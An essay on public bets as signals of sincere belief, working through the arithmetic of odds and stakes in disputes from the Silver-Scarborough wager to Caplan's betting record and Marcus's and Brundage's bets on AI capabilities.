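# Bets as costly signals of credibility in AI forecasting debates

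## Why a bet can make a claim more credible

In a bet on a forecast, two people who disagree about a future event each stake money or something else of value, and whoever is wrong pays the other. Some economists hold that willingness to bet is evidence of sincere belief, because people who bet on claims they don't believe should expect to lose money. They call such a bet a costly signal, which is informative because it costs more for people who lack the quality it signals than for people who have it. Commentators on artificial intelligence, where many forecasts are bold and loosely worded, now challenge one another to bets for this reason. The best-known statement of the argument comes from a dispute about a US election.

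In the autumn of 2012 Nate Silver, who wrote the polling blog FiveThirtyEight for the New York Times, gave Barack Obama a high chance of re-election. Joe Scarborough, a television host and former Republican congressman, wrote that anyone who thought the race "anything but a toss-up" was an ideologue. Silver replied with a tweet proposing that Scarborough donate $1,000 to the American Red Cross if Obama won, and that Silver donate the same amount if Mitt Romney won (Rieder 2012, *Score This One for Nate Silver*). Scarborough suggested that they both donate immediately. Silver doubled the offer and, according to Mediaite's *NY Times' Public Editor Deems Nate Silver's Wager On Obama Win 'Inappropriate'*, called it "half playful and half serious". Margaret Sullivan, the newspaper's public editor, thought the wager was a bad idea that would help critics paint Silver as a partisan.

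Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, took Silver's side in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with his colleague Tyler Cowen. Tabarrok argued that a bet "costs the bullshitter more than the non-bullshitter", so willingness to bet signals honest belief. In a 2013 follow-up on the same blog, *Bets and Beliefs*, he added that a tax on bullshit reduces its supply, because people who may have to bet think more carefully and say more exactly what they mean.

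A bet can make a claim more precise without showing that the person offering it is sincere, as the 2012 quarrel between Scarborough and Silver illustrates. Scarborough was talking about the close national polls, while Silver was talking about the chance of winning enough electoral votes. A candidate can be barely ahead in the polls and still be a strong favourite to win the election. Silver's terms ("if Obama wins") meant that both men were addressing the same question. Writing the terms down made the dispute more precise, and would have done so even if the stake had been ten dollars or nobody had taken the bet. Whether the offer also showed sincerity depends on the odds and the sums.

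### What accepting a bet reveals

Two economist bloggers, Brad DeLong and Noah Smith, once bet on inflation, and DeLong (2014) printed the terms in *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!*. If core consumer prices rose by more than 5% over any twelve months in the three years to July 2015, while unemployment averaged at least 6%, DeLong would buy Smith a pizza dinner and pay him 49 times its cost on top. Otherwise, Smith would owe DeLong one dinner. That dinner was Smith's stake, the amount he would lose if he lost the bet, and the odds were 50 to 1.

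Let q be the probability Smith privately gave to winning. Smith's expected gain in dinners was 50q − (1 − q), which is positive when q exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. In general, someone who risks L to win W breaks even at a probability of L/(L+W). DeLong risked 50 to win 1, and so needed to be more than 98% sure that the conditions would not be met.

Accepting a bet shows only a bound on a person's credence. An observer who knows only about this bet can infer that Smith's credence in high inflation was above 2% and DeLong's was below 2%, but not whether Smith thought it was 3% or 60% likely.

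By the same arithmetic, Silver's offer backed a weaker claim than his forecast. An even-money bet breaks even at 50%, so the offer showed only that he thought Obama was more likely than not to win. His model gave Obama 80.9% on the day Rieder wrote, and to back that figure Silver would have had to risk about $4,240 against Scarborough's $1,000. Scarborough could also decline without contradicting his own stated view, because an even-money bet has an expected value of zero for someone who really thinks a race is a toss-up. Odds somewhere between the two men's stated views would have tested both. If Silver had risked $2,000 against $1,000, someone who sincerely believed the race was a toss-up would have expected to gain $500 by accepting, and Silver would still have expected to gain $427. Scarborough would have found it harder to explain a refusal on those terms.

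Obama won, a result about 1.6 times as probable under Silver's forecast (0.809) as under Scarborough's (0.5). This is weak evidence in Silver's favour, and a single election could hardly have settled whose method was better.

### How large the stake must be

Tabarrok's argument needs the insincere speaker to find betting too expensive, and pundits are paid for talking. Suppose a bold claim brings a pundit attention worth B, that the pundit privately believes the claim at q, below one half, and that making the claim in public now means accepting an even-money bet of S. The pundit loses S with probability 1 − q and wins S with probability q, an expected loss of S(1 − 2q). Making the claim still pays as long as B is larger than that. The bet deters the pundit only when

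S > B/(1 − 2q).

A sincere speaker, with q above one half, expects to profit at any stake and so always bets. An insincere speaker bets only when the stake is below the threshold. An observer can therefore tell them apart when the stake is above the threshold, but learns almost nothing from a bet below it.

| Pundit's real credence in the claim | Expected loss per $100 staked | Stake needed to cancel $1,000 of attention |
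|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 | $1,250 |
| 30% | $40 | $2,500 |
| 40% | $20 | $5,000 |
| 45% | $10 | $10,000 |

At a credence of 30%, a $100 bet costs the pundit $40 on average and leaves $960 of the benefit. The last row matters more for ordinary punditry, where the usual fault is exaggeration and outright invention is rare. At even money, it takes a very large stake to deter someone who half-believes a claim, and a bet does not deter someone who believes it at 70% but announces it as 90% certain. Odds that match the announcement deter exaggeration better. If the speaker must risk $9 to win $1, the person at 70% loses about 22 cents on average per dollar staked, so a stake of $4,500 cancels the $1,000 benefit.

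These figures assume that bettors care only about average winnings and that the bet adds nothing to B. The second assumption is doubtful, since a public bet itself attracts attention. A commenter on a post by the economist Robin Hanson at Overcoming Bias wrote that a bet can be a way of buying persuasiveness. The reply was that, all else equal, a person who believes more strongly will bet more. That is true, but an outsider rarely knows that all else is equal. Bettors also differ in wealth. A reader of Bryan Caplan, a George Mason economist known for public bets, commented on the Bet On It post *The Silence of the Bets* that $1,000 from a highly paid academic hardly counts as serious.

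### Betting a forecaster's salary

Sullivan worried that a bet would give Silver an interest in Obama's victory. Tabarrok replied that Silver need not take the Obama side, because someone who believes a model should be content with either side of a bet at the model's odds. The newspaper could place part of Silver's salary in a blind trust, bet it at those odds on a side chosen at random, and tell Silver which side only after the election. Silver would then be "disinterested in the outcome but very interested in the accuracy of the forecast".

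The first half of that is right, but the second half is weaker than it sounds. If a contract pays one dollar when Obama wins, Silver might report a probability p while privately believing q. The trust tosses a coin to decide whether to buy or sell the contract at price p. Buying yields q − p on average and selling yields p − q, so the expected payoff is zero whether Silver reports his true belief or an arbitrary figure such as 5%.

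What changes is the variance, the average squared size of the win or loss, which is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The variance is smallest when p equals q. For a forecaster who believes 80%, it is 0.16 with an honest report, 0.20 with a report of 100% and 0.25 with a report of 50%. The scheme therefore rewards accuracy only to the extent that the forecaster dislikes risk, and that dislike may be slight when only a modest share of salary is at stake.

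Other arrangements build the penalty for misreporting into the average payoff itself. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) describes a football contest whose players report a probability for each game and score 100 − 400x², where x is the probability they gave to the losing team. The expected score is 100 minus 400 times the expression above. A player who believes 80% expects 36 points for saying 80%, 20 for saying 100% and 0 for saying 50%. Letting a well-informed opponent choose which side of the bet to take would also work, because a misreport would then cost the forecaster the gap between p and q on every contract.

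All of this assumes that the forecaster states numbers. In Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*, Kevin Drum wondered how such a market would treat columnists who write that Obama can win if he makes the case for activist government. The Times would have to attach clear conditions and firm odds to every prediction, and Drum suspected it would have trouble finding columnists if it did.

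### Hedges

The pizza bet does not support the 2% conclusion, because Smith also bet on the opposite side of the same question. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), Smith disclosed this second bet, made with Patrick Chovanec at only 25 to 1. If inflation passed 5%, Smith would collect 50 dinners from DeLong and owe Chovanec 25. If it did not, Smith would lose one dinner to DeLong and win one from Chovanec. Smith could not lose overall, so the two bets together were compatible with any belief about inflation.

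The general point, from finance, is that what a bet does for its holder depends on everything else the holder owns. Someone with cash in the bank loses when prices rise, and may bet on inflation as a hedge, so that the bet pays out when their savings lose value. The loss being hedged need not be financial. Smith imagined betting on a Sarah Palin presidency as partial consolation for living through one, and readers of a *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* thread on the forum LessWrong recalled Stephen Hawking's bet against the existence of black holes, which would have given him some consolation if his many years of research had turned out to be about nothing.

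When a bet also serves as a hedge, accepting it implies a lower minimum credence. Suppose someone risks L to win W, and a dollar is worth m times as much to them if they win the bet as if they lose it. Their break-even probability falls from L/(L+W) to L/(L+mW), so at even money with m = 3, they will accept at any credence above 25%. This matters most for bets about large changes in the world. The LessWrong post *Should you announce your bets publicly?* discusses a twenty-year bet on economic growth, and its author would happily take, as insurance, the side that pays if the growth fails to arrive, even at an expected loss.

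Tabarrok conceded Smith's point about the pizza bets but denied that such bets were typical. Most personal bets create an asset that is traded nowhere else, so the bettor cannot cancel the bet in another market. For example, Tabarrok once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a particular question, and nobody sells the other side of that bet. This argument shows that bettors can rarely offset a bet exactly. It is a weaker answer to the insurance motive, because a single bet can serve as insurance for a person whose life would go worse in one outcome. Dourado took a middle position in *Some points on betting*. He argued that people are already heavily exposed to their own success and have some reason not to add to that exposure, but that the prospect of winning should often outweigh this, so an observer can still learn something from a refusal to bet.

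### Portfolios and the tax on ideas

Cowen's resistance to betting predates Tabarrok's slogan. In March 2009, after the economist Paul Krugman declined to bet against fellow economist Greg Mankiw over the Obama administration's growth forecasts, a reader asked Cowen for comment. Cowen answered on Marginal Revolution that a duty to bet would be "a tax upon ideas". He argued that a blogger with opinions on hundreds of topics might face hundreds of challengers and could reasonably turn them all away. He added that people's real bets are their investments, which nobody demands to see.

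A follow-up on Marginal Revolution (2009) added the objection that an offer to bet may suggest that the speaker relies on private information and lacks confidence in the public evidence. The objection has some merit. A commenter at Overcoming Bias compared an engineer who hands over a circuit diagram with a bet that it works to one who includes a competent analysis instead. The analysis is worth more, and the bet may even make people suspect that no analysis exists. Even if the bet proves that the engineer believes in the circuit, that belief is little evidence that the circuit works unless the engineer is usually right.

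In his reply on Econlib (2009), Caplan first said that the betting norm taxes false ideas, then that it also taxes thinking out loud, and finally that it taxes thinking out loud and then refusing to back down when listeners object. The last version is the most defensible, but it does not fully answer Farrell's worry in *Cheap Talk* (2009) that a commentator who is usually wrong may still be worth reading for a neglected way of seeing things. Dourado likewise feared that people would repeat conventional views to avoid being asked to bet. That fear is well founded when bets are at even odds, since someone who backs an idea with a 10% chance of being right will lose nine times in ten, even if the idea would be very valuable if right. Long odds remove the problem, provided the speaker admits that the chance is only 10%.

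By 2013 Cowen had summarized the position in a line that Smith quoted with approval: "portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing." Cowen explained on Marginal Revolution that small personal bets are like sports loyalties. They are too small to affect anyone's finances, so people make them to express something. In his view, whom people marry, how much they spend and what they do with their time are better evidence of what they really think.

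Caplan and Tabarrok have the stronger argument about whether portfolios reveal beliefs. Tabarrok pointed out that there are far more possible states of the world than assets, and an index fund bundles together economic policy, risk and much else. Nobody can infer a stranger's view on one disputed question from their investments, a challenge Caplan posed in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*. In Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* (2021), Caplan added that a person may expect unemployment to fall to 4% and have no reason to buy shares, because share prices may already reflect the fall. A bet against someone who disagrees would still pay off if unemployment fell as predicted.

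Cowen's case is stronger for small bets. Caplan answers that people keep separate mental accounts, so a bet on inflation makes them think about inflation however little is at stake. Cowen noticed that this fits poorly with Caplan's own theory of "rational irrationality", in which people become more rational as their private stakes rise. The threshold B/(1 − 2q) also supports Cowen's case. But experiments are needed to show whether a few dollars change what people say.

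### Experiments with paid answers

Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) offered one such test as support for the slogan. In the study, published as *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently. Some respondents were entered in a raffle for a gift card, with a better chance of winning the more they got right, and the gap between the parties was 55% smaller among them than among respondents who were offered nothing. In a second experiment, the researchers paid for correct answers and paid a smaller amount for "don't know", and the gap shrank by 80%. Much of the apparent disagreement seems to have come from people who were cheering for their side or who didn't know the answer.

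More recent work on forecasts is divided. For *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) surveyed people in September 2024 and March 2025, before and after Donald Trump returned to office, and collected about 2,000 responses on inflation over the coming year. Among respondents paid a flat fee, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.72% to 11.62% between the surveys, while Republicans' fell from 6.02% to −2.12%. Other respondents could earn up to $10, paid a year later, depending on how accurate their forecasts were. Paying for accuracy cut the gap between the parties' distributions of forecasts by about 70%.

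Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, found almost no such effect only weeks later among respondents from the same online platform. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Graham asked more than 2,800 adults to predict official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation that had not yet come out, and offered some of them $2 for a correct number. The partisan gap was 0.44 standard deviations without the bonus and 0.38 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People offered the bonus took longer and looked up more, but they still disagreed, apparently because they believed their answers. Graham's prize was smaller than Rholes and Wabitsch's and all-or-nothing, which may explain part of the contrast, but about 40% of published estimates in this literature are also null.

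Even the favourable results apply only partly to pundits. A survey respondent has no audience, so B is little more than the pleasure of backing one's party, and a gift card can outweigh it. These respondents also could not lose money. The experiments support the view that small payments can remove idle talk among people who earn nothing by talking, but they do not show how a small bet affects someone who talks for a living.

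The stake may not have to be real money. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared two online exchanges where people traded contracts on American football games. Traders risked their own cash on TradeSports, while on NewsFutures they used play money and the most successful could bid for a few prizes. For 208 games in 2003, the researchers took each exchange's last price before noon on match day as its forecast. The average error, meaning the probability given to the team that lost, was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money, a difference far smaller than its standard error of 0.016. They suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information, but it also gives the richest traders the most influence, whereas NewsFutures traders could become rich only through earlier correct predictions.

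The study grew out of a bet. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls challenging the economist Justin Wolfers, who had defended real-money markets, to stake a good Californian wine against a French one. The play-money exchange finished the season sixth in a contest that also included 1,947 individual forecasters, and the real-money exchange finished eighth, so Wolfers, by then a co-author of the study, sent a bottle of chardonnay.

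## What a long betting record shows: Bryan Caplan

A NewsFutures trader's balance was in effect a record of past accuracy. Bryan Caplan's case for public betting rests on the same kind of record. In *What a Bet Shows* (2017), he conceded that a single bet is weak evidence, because the winner may have been lucky or the loser may have offered foolish odds. He compared one win to one tennis match and a betting record to a tennis ranking. Caplan had by then won all 14 of his bets, and he wrote that a person with such a record "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment".

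Caplan thinks this is especially true of people who keep what he calls the Bettor's Oath. The forecasting site Metaculus quotes its central promise, which applies whenever someone challenges a statement: "I will bet on my words, refine them, or recant." They also promise not to shame a losing opponent, because Caplan thinks people who bet and lose deserve more honour than people who only talk. He advises readers to stop following pundits who refuse to bet, because nobody has time to check every pundit's arguments.

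### Twenty wins in twenty

In September 2010 Caplan published a list of ten bets, compiled by a student named Brian McDonald. Only one had been settled. Most were for $100 or less at even odds, and in most Caplan bet against a dramatic event, such as 10% inflation in the United States or 500 deaths from riots and terrorism in France. Caplan (2016) listed nine wins, no losses and 13 pending bets. His wins reached 14 in June 2017 and 20 on the first day of 2020, when Caplan (2020) predicted that he would almost surely lose eventually. The count stood at 23 in *Bet On It* (2022), the post that opened his new blog. His latest count in his own words seems to be 23 out of 23, in The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023).

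How much a run of 20 wins proves depends on how safe the bets were. If Caplan had a 50% chance of winning each bet, he would win all 20 about once in a million tries. With an 80% chance of winning each bet, he would win all 20 1.2% of the time, rising to 12% at 90% and 36% at 95%. His average chance was probably not much below 86%, because even at that level he would win all 20 only about one time in twenty. An observer can therefore be fairly confident that the bets were safe, but cannot tell from the count alone whether Caplan saw something that others had missed or whether any sensible person would have taken his side.

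The economist Scott Sumner wrote on Econlib (2020), just after Caplan's twentieth win, that he would have taken Caplan's side in most of the bets. He would have expected to win about 16 of the 20, so he still found winning all 20 extraordinary. He doubted that pure luck explained it. Among tens of millions of American investors, a few dozen will have freakish runs by chance, but very few intellectuals have published 20 bets.

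How much a winning bet shows about skill also depends on the odds. In 2007 Caplan staked $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next US president. That bet breaks even at 99.5%, so someone who was 99% sure would have lost about a dollar on average by making it. Offering such odds shows very strong belief, but winning is almost no evidence of skill, because hardly anyone expected Paul to win. Caplan got much better odds from the columnist Steve Pearlstein, who bet him $50 at even odds that Ted Cruz would win the Republican nomination in 2016. A reader of Caplan (2016) pointed out that a prediction market was offering 10 to 1 against Cruz. If the market was right, Caplan could expect to gain about $40, but he could have seen that by looking up the market price, without any special insight.

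Some of the bets were harder. At the start of 2008, Caplan bet $100 at even odds that gasoline would cost no more than $3.00 a gallon, in 2008 dollars, ten years later. A reader of the 2010 list told him he would lose that one badly. Caplan won, though Sumner thinks he might have lost badly without the fracking boom. The same reader could not imagine him losing his bet on the European Union, which he won by a month.

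### Choosing claims and opponents

Caplan chooses which claims to challenge. He explains in *Why I Win* (2016) that he starts from long-run averages, treats the latest news as a distraction and rushes to bet when someone takes "hyperbolic poetry as literal truth". For a bet with Cowen on unemployment, he looked at the figures back to 1948 and assumed the future would resemble them. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, credits him with good judgement about which bets to make. A reader commented that, as far as he knew, Caplan had never said how many bets he had turned down.

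The people he challenges also choose whether to accept. When the commentator John Podhoretz wrote that a diplomatic deal effectively ensured a nuclear-armed Iran within ten years, Caplan tried to get him to bet but failed. The win count excludes such refusals and covers only people who were confident enough to accept or didn't mind losing $100. Another reader of Gelman's blog suspected that many of the losers didn't mind losing and were paying a small sum to make a statement. That is plausible, since a little publicity may be worth more than the average loss on so small a bet, and it would mean that some of Caplan's wins may have come from people who did not believe what they were betting on.

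The comparison with tennis is weakest here, because tennis players cannot choose whom they meet in a tournament. One reader of *Why I Win* called Caplan a "microstakes bum hunter", which is poker slang for a player who seeks out weak opponents at low stakes.

Caplan says he looks for people who exaggerate, so he does not treat this as a criticism. He argued on Econlib in 2021 that if he knows even one disputed fact about the future, honest opponents will bet against him and he will take their money. In Bet On It he wrote that the purpose of betting is to draw a bright line between serious and frivolous thinkers. That is a good answer if the record is meant to show that confident pundits often exaggerate, since the bets then test the pundits. It is a weaker defence of his claim to superior judgement, because an outsider assessing that claim would want to see how he does when a well-informed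 opponent picks the subject.

Caplan's advice to ignore people who won't bet can exclude forecasters who are confident but have other reasons to refuse. In a December 2024 post on Econlib, Sumner wrote that he refuses because small winnings would not change his life, collecting them from strangers would be a nuisance, and hostile readers would pester him with further challenges. Before that year's US election, he had given Donald Trump, who went on to win, a 75% chance when, as he recalled, betting markets gave 60% to 65%. He still did not bet, because he couldn't face the trouble of opening an account.

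### The European Union bet

The conservative commentator Mark Steyn wrote in his book *America Alone* that a prediction of the EU's collapse by 2020 was "a rather cautious estimate". In 2008 Caplan offered to bet him $100 at even odds that no EU member with more than 10 million people would officially withdraw before 1 January 2020. Steyn accepted, and so did David Henderson, who blogged alongside Caplan at Econlib. When Britain voted to leave in 2016, Steyn declared victory and several of Caplan's friends advised him to concede. Caplan refused, because he had put "officially withdraws" in the terms to deal with this kind of delay. Britain did not leave until 31 January 2020, so Caplan won.

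In *I Win My EU Bet* (2020), Caplan admitted that he had been lucky, but pointed out that Steyn's original claim was nowhere near true, since one country's departure is not a collapse. If Britain had left five weeks sooner, Caplan would have lost the bet even though he was right about the claim that provoked it. An outsider who knew only who had paid would have credited Steyn with foresight.

The wording seems to have diverged from the original dispute when Caplan drew up the terms. One country's exit is much easier to verify than a collapse, and also much more likely, which made the bet more attractive to the other side. Henderson had made no extreme predictions about the EU. According to Caplan, he took the bet because he thought the terms were too generous. Steyn paid, but in a reply that Caplan reprinted in *Steyn on Our EU Bet*, he said he had understood the bet to be about whether popular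 hostility to the EU would find political expression by 2020. On that reading, he was right. Years later, commenters on Caplan's newer blog were still arguing about the terms. One called a single departure "a very bad proxy" for collapse, while another thought a loss for Caplan would have been the real technicality.

Caplan worried about the bet more than $100 would explain. By his own account, he spent far too much time over two years checking election odds and wondering whether he could save his perfect record. This partly answers the complaint that his stakes are too small, since he also stood to lose his streak. But protecting the streak also gives him a reason to avoid close bets, and he wrote that he would remember the emotional toll before betting again. A commenter replied that a bettor who never loses is passing up too many good bets. At equal stakes, 50 wins and 10 losses earn twice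 as much as 20 wins and no losses.

### The AI exam bet

In January 2023 Caplan gave his latest midterm in labour economics to ChatGPT, OpenAI's recently released chatbot, after Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their students. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, and Caplan concluded that enthusiasts were choosing its best answers to show people. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the research group Epoch AI, thought a D was remarkable progress because computers could barely make sense of English ten years earlier, and he challenged Caplan to a bet.

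Caplan published the terms in *AI Bet!* (2023). By 30 January 2029, he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett selects, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five. The stakes are $500 a side, and Barnett paid his in advance. Caplan grades the exams on the same scale he uses for students. If Barnett thinks an exam or a grade was unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist they both accept, who may replace that exam with an earlier one. If the judge excludes more than four exams, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back.

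Caplan relied on a base rate, his estimate that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promise. He later wrote that an even mix of As and Bs by 2029 would not have surprised him. If each exam were an independent coin toss between an A and a B, the chance of five or more As would be 7/64, or 11%, so Caplan would have had about an 89% chance of winning.

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, that March. Barnett gave it the same midterm, tried to imitate Caplan's strict grading, and reported in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* (2023) that it scored 66, above the 60 needed for an A. One of Caplan's readers then ran the exam again, and Caplan graded the answers himself. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), he gave GPT-4 a 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He first thought that his own blog post, which included suggested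 answers, was in the training data. To check, he gave GPT-4 the midterm for an entirely new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023) reports that it got 74 out of 90, the top score.

After the first result, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." But he did not concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. This made financial sense, since conceding would have cost him $500 for certain, while continuing at those odds would cost $350 to $400 on average, and inflation was reducing the real value of the debt. He does not appear to have conceded since, though models have improved so much that his chance is presumably now far below 10%.

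Caplan stood to gain money if GPT-4 got a poor grade, but he gave it an A. Some readers thought he took off marks when its answers disagreed with his politics. On one question, for instance, he wanted the answer to say that the real purpose of a universal basic income experiment was to convince supporters that the policy was misguided. Even so, grading honestly against his own interest is better evidence that he can be trusted than winning another bet against an overconfident pundit would be.

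### Betting against drama

Caplan told The Guardian that he is "almost always betting against drama". One loss after 23 wins would leave him with a success rate of 96%, close to the 95% base rate he had relied on. The exam result therefore doesn't show that his rule is a bad way to win bets at even odds. But someone who follows the rule can have a long winning streak without being able to spot the exceptions. If 5% of bold claims come true, someone who bets against every one without looking into any has a 36% chance of winning 20 in a row. Until a dramatic event happens, nobody can distinguish this bettor from one who would have seen it coming. A reader of *AI Bet!* made a similar point, warning that anyone who always predicts "no" will miss every transformative technology until it is obvious.

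A simple count of wins and losses also treats all mistakes as equal, though being wrong about AI could matter much more than being wrong about Ted Cruz. Caplan did change his mind somewhat, telling The Guardian that he now expected larger economic effects, and sooner, but that they could be ten times as big as he had thought and still not be huge. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he was still betting against the most dramatic forecasts about AI.

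He is also losing a bet about the climate. In 2014 he offered to bet, at 2 to 1 in his favour, that a recent pause in global warming would last another 15 years. The economist Yoram Bauman gave him 3 to 1, so Caplan risked $333.33 to win $1,000 and needed a 25% chance of winning to break even on average. Caplan wins if the average global temperature for 2015–2029 is no more than 0.05°C above the average for the previous 15 years. Bauman (2026) writes in *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* that the next four years would have to be about 1.24°C colder than the past eleven for Caplan to win. Bauman had suggested doubling the stakes every year until one of them gave in, but Caplan declined.

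Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, expresses his scepticism about AI more precisely. Caplan sets out the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, inflation-adjusted world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years would take growth of about 7% a year, and Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in history. Caplan needs to be more than 83% sure of winning to expect a profit, so accepting these terms reveals more about his beliefs than an even-money bet would. Caplan also judges the outcome, and Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it merely "plausible" that output passed either threshold. Caplan has promised to count production that official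 statistics might miss, such as factories that AI systems build in space for their own purposes.

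## Offers, odds and terms: Gary Marcus's bets on AI capabilities

Caplan's record covers only people who agreed to bet with him. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, has made his largest offers to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, who never replied. At the end of May 2022 Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that Musk was wrong. He named five tasks: following a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if AI could do three of them in 2029. Other people added money until the offer reached $500,000. In June 2024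 Marcus added that a single system must do all three, a condition that anyone who had accepted in 2022 could have disputed.

Musk made a bolder forecast in April 2024, guessing that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". This time Marcus offered to bet $1 million, and he reports in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. Musk did not answer that either.

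### What an unanswered offer shows

Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, told Musk to take the first bet if he believed his forecast and otherwise to admit that it was an off-the-cuff hunch. They also called half a million dollars "chump change" for him, which weakens the demand, because he had almost nothing to gain by replying even if he believed his forecast. Marcus also thinks Musk's forecasts push up his companies' share prices. If so, Musk could have taken the bet without believing his forecast, lost, and still come out ahead.

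Musk's silence was also easy to predict. After the 2024 offer, one of Marcus's readers set up a prediction market, and 93% expected Musk not to accept. If 93% was the right probability, his silence could raise an observer's credence that he was insincere by a factor of at most 1/0.93, so someone who started at 50% could go no higher than 54%.

A few days after making the offer, Marcus wrote, "If I were Elon, I wouldn't take the bet either." Marcus only needed to find one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not, and he thought there might be millions. That is a good reason to decline only for someone who doubts the forecast. Musk had a better excuse, since he had said "my guess" and "probably". If he meant little more than 50%, an even-money bet was almost as unattractive to him as Silver's was to Scarborough.

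The offer is more informative about Marcus. It could cost him money only if Musk accepted, so if the probability of acceptance is a, the stake needed to deter an insincere challenger rises from B/(1 − 2q) to B/(a(1 − 2q)). If a was 7%, offering $1 million was as strong a deterrent as a certain bet of $70,000, which is still a serious sum for most professors, provided they would pay. But the 2022 offer also brought Marcus publicity, with close to 10,000 views of his newsletter within a couple of hours and an article in Fortune.

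Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly scoring of AI forecasts, rates a version of Musk's forecast for 2025 "mostly false", but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. On 31 August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) complains that this is the old forecast with a later date and says Musk ignored another million-dollar offer. The missed date is better evidence of Musk's reliability as a forecaster than his silence on either offer is of his sincerity.

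### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years. On 30 December 2024 they published *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks drawn from Marcus's earlier offers, without the ones that need a robot. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can do seven or fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

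| Task | What a judge can go by |
|---|---|
| Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Questions with agreed answers |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what the text only implies | Questions with agreed answers |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries with no invented facts | Fact-checking, plus taste |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Results of play |
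| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | A search for the cases, plus lawyers' opinions |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Tests, which can miss bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction | Taste |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Taste |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Experts' opinions |
| Convert published proofs into a form that software can verify | A proof checker |

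The AI must write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries "with little or no human involvement". A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if necessary. A task can count even if no company has attempted it, provided the judges find it feasible at modest cost. The suggested limits are $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Ten separate systems would not qualify, but some tailoring to each task is allowed.

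The terms of the proof task changed after publication. It originally covered "arbitrary" proofs from the literature, but the mathematician Daniel Litt objected. After he discussed it with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had framed it, the test became 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Their proofs may rely only on results in existing formal libraries, or on results the AI can reach from those libraries with limited extra reading. The AI must get all 20 right.

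Brundage wins only if an AI does at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of them require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel prize, so he would lose even if an AI did the other seven.

### Ten to one

Brundage risks $20,000 to direct $2,000, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning (20/22) to break even, while Marcus needs about 9%. Even if the other seven tasks were certain, each of the three hardest would have to be at least 55% likely for Brundage to break even, assuming they were independent. Forecasters thought he had been much too generous. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, a fair bet would have had Marcus risking almost five times as much as Brundage.

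Marcus and Brundage added a note asking people not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Accepting them implies only that Marcus thought he had at least a one in eleven chance of winning, or about 9%. His actual estimate could have been higher, because the odds reflected Brundage's confidence and Marcus had no reason to turn down better terms than he needed.

According to a footnote, both men pledged to donate their own sum whoever wins, so if Brundage wins he will still give away $20,000, but to a charity he picks himself. Because he pays the same amount either way, the bet costs him as much if he is bluffing as if he believes his forecast. His stake therefore shows that he will pay for a public test of his views, but not whether he holds them.

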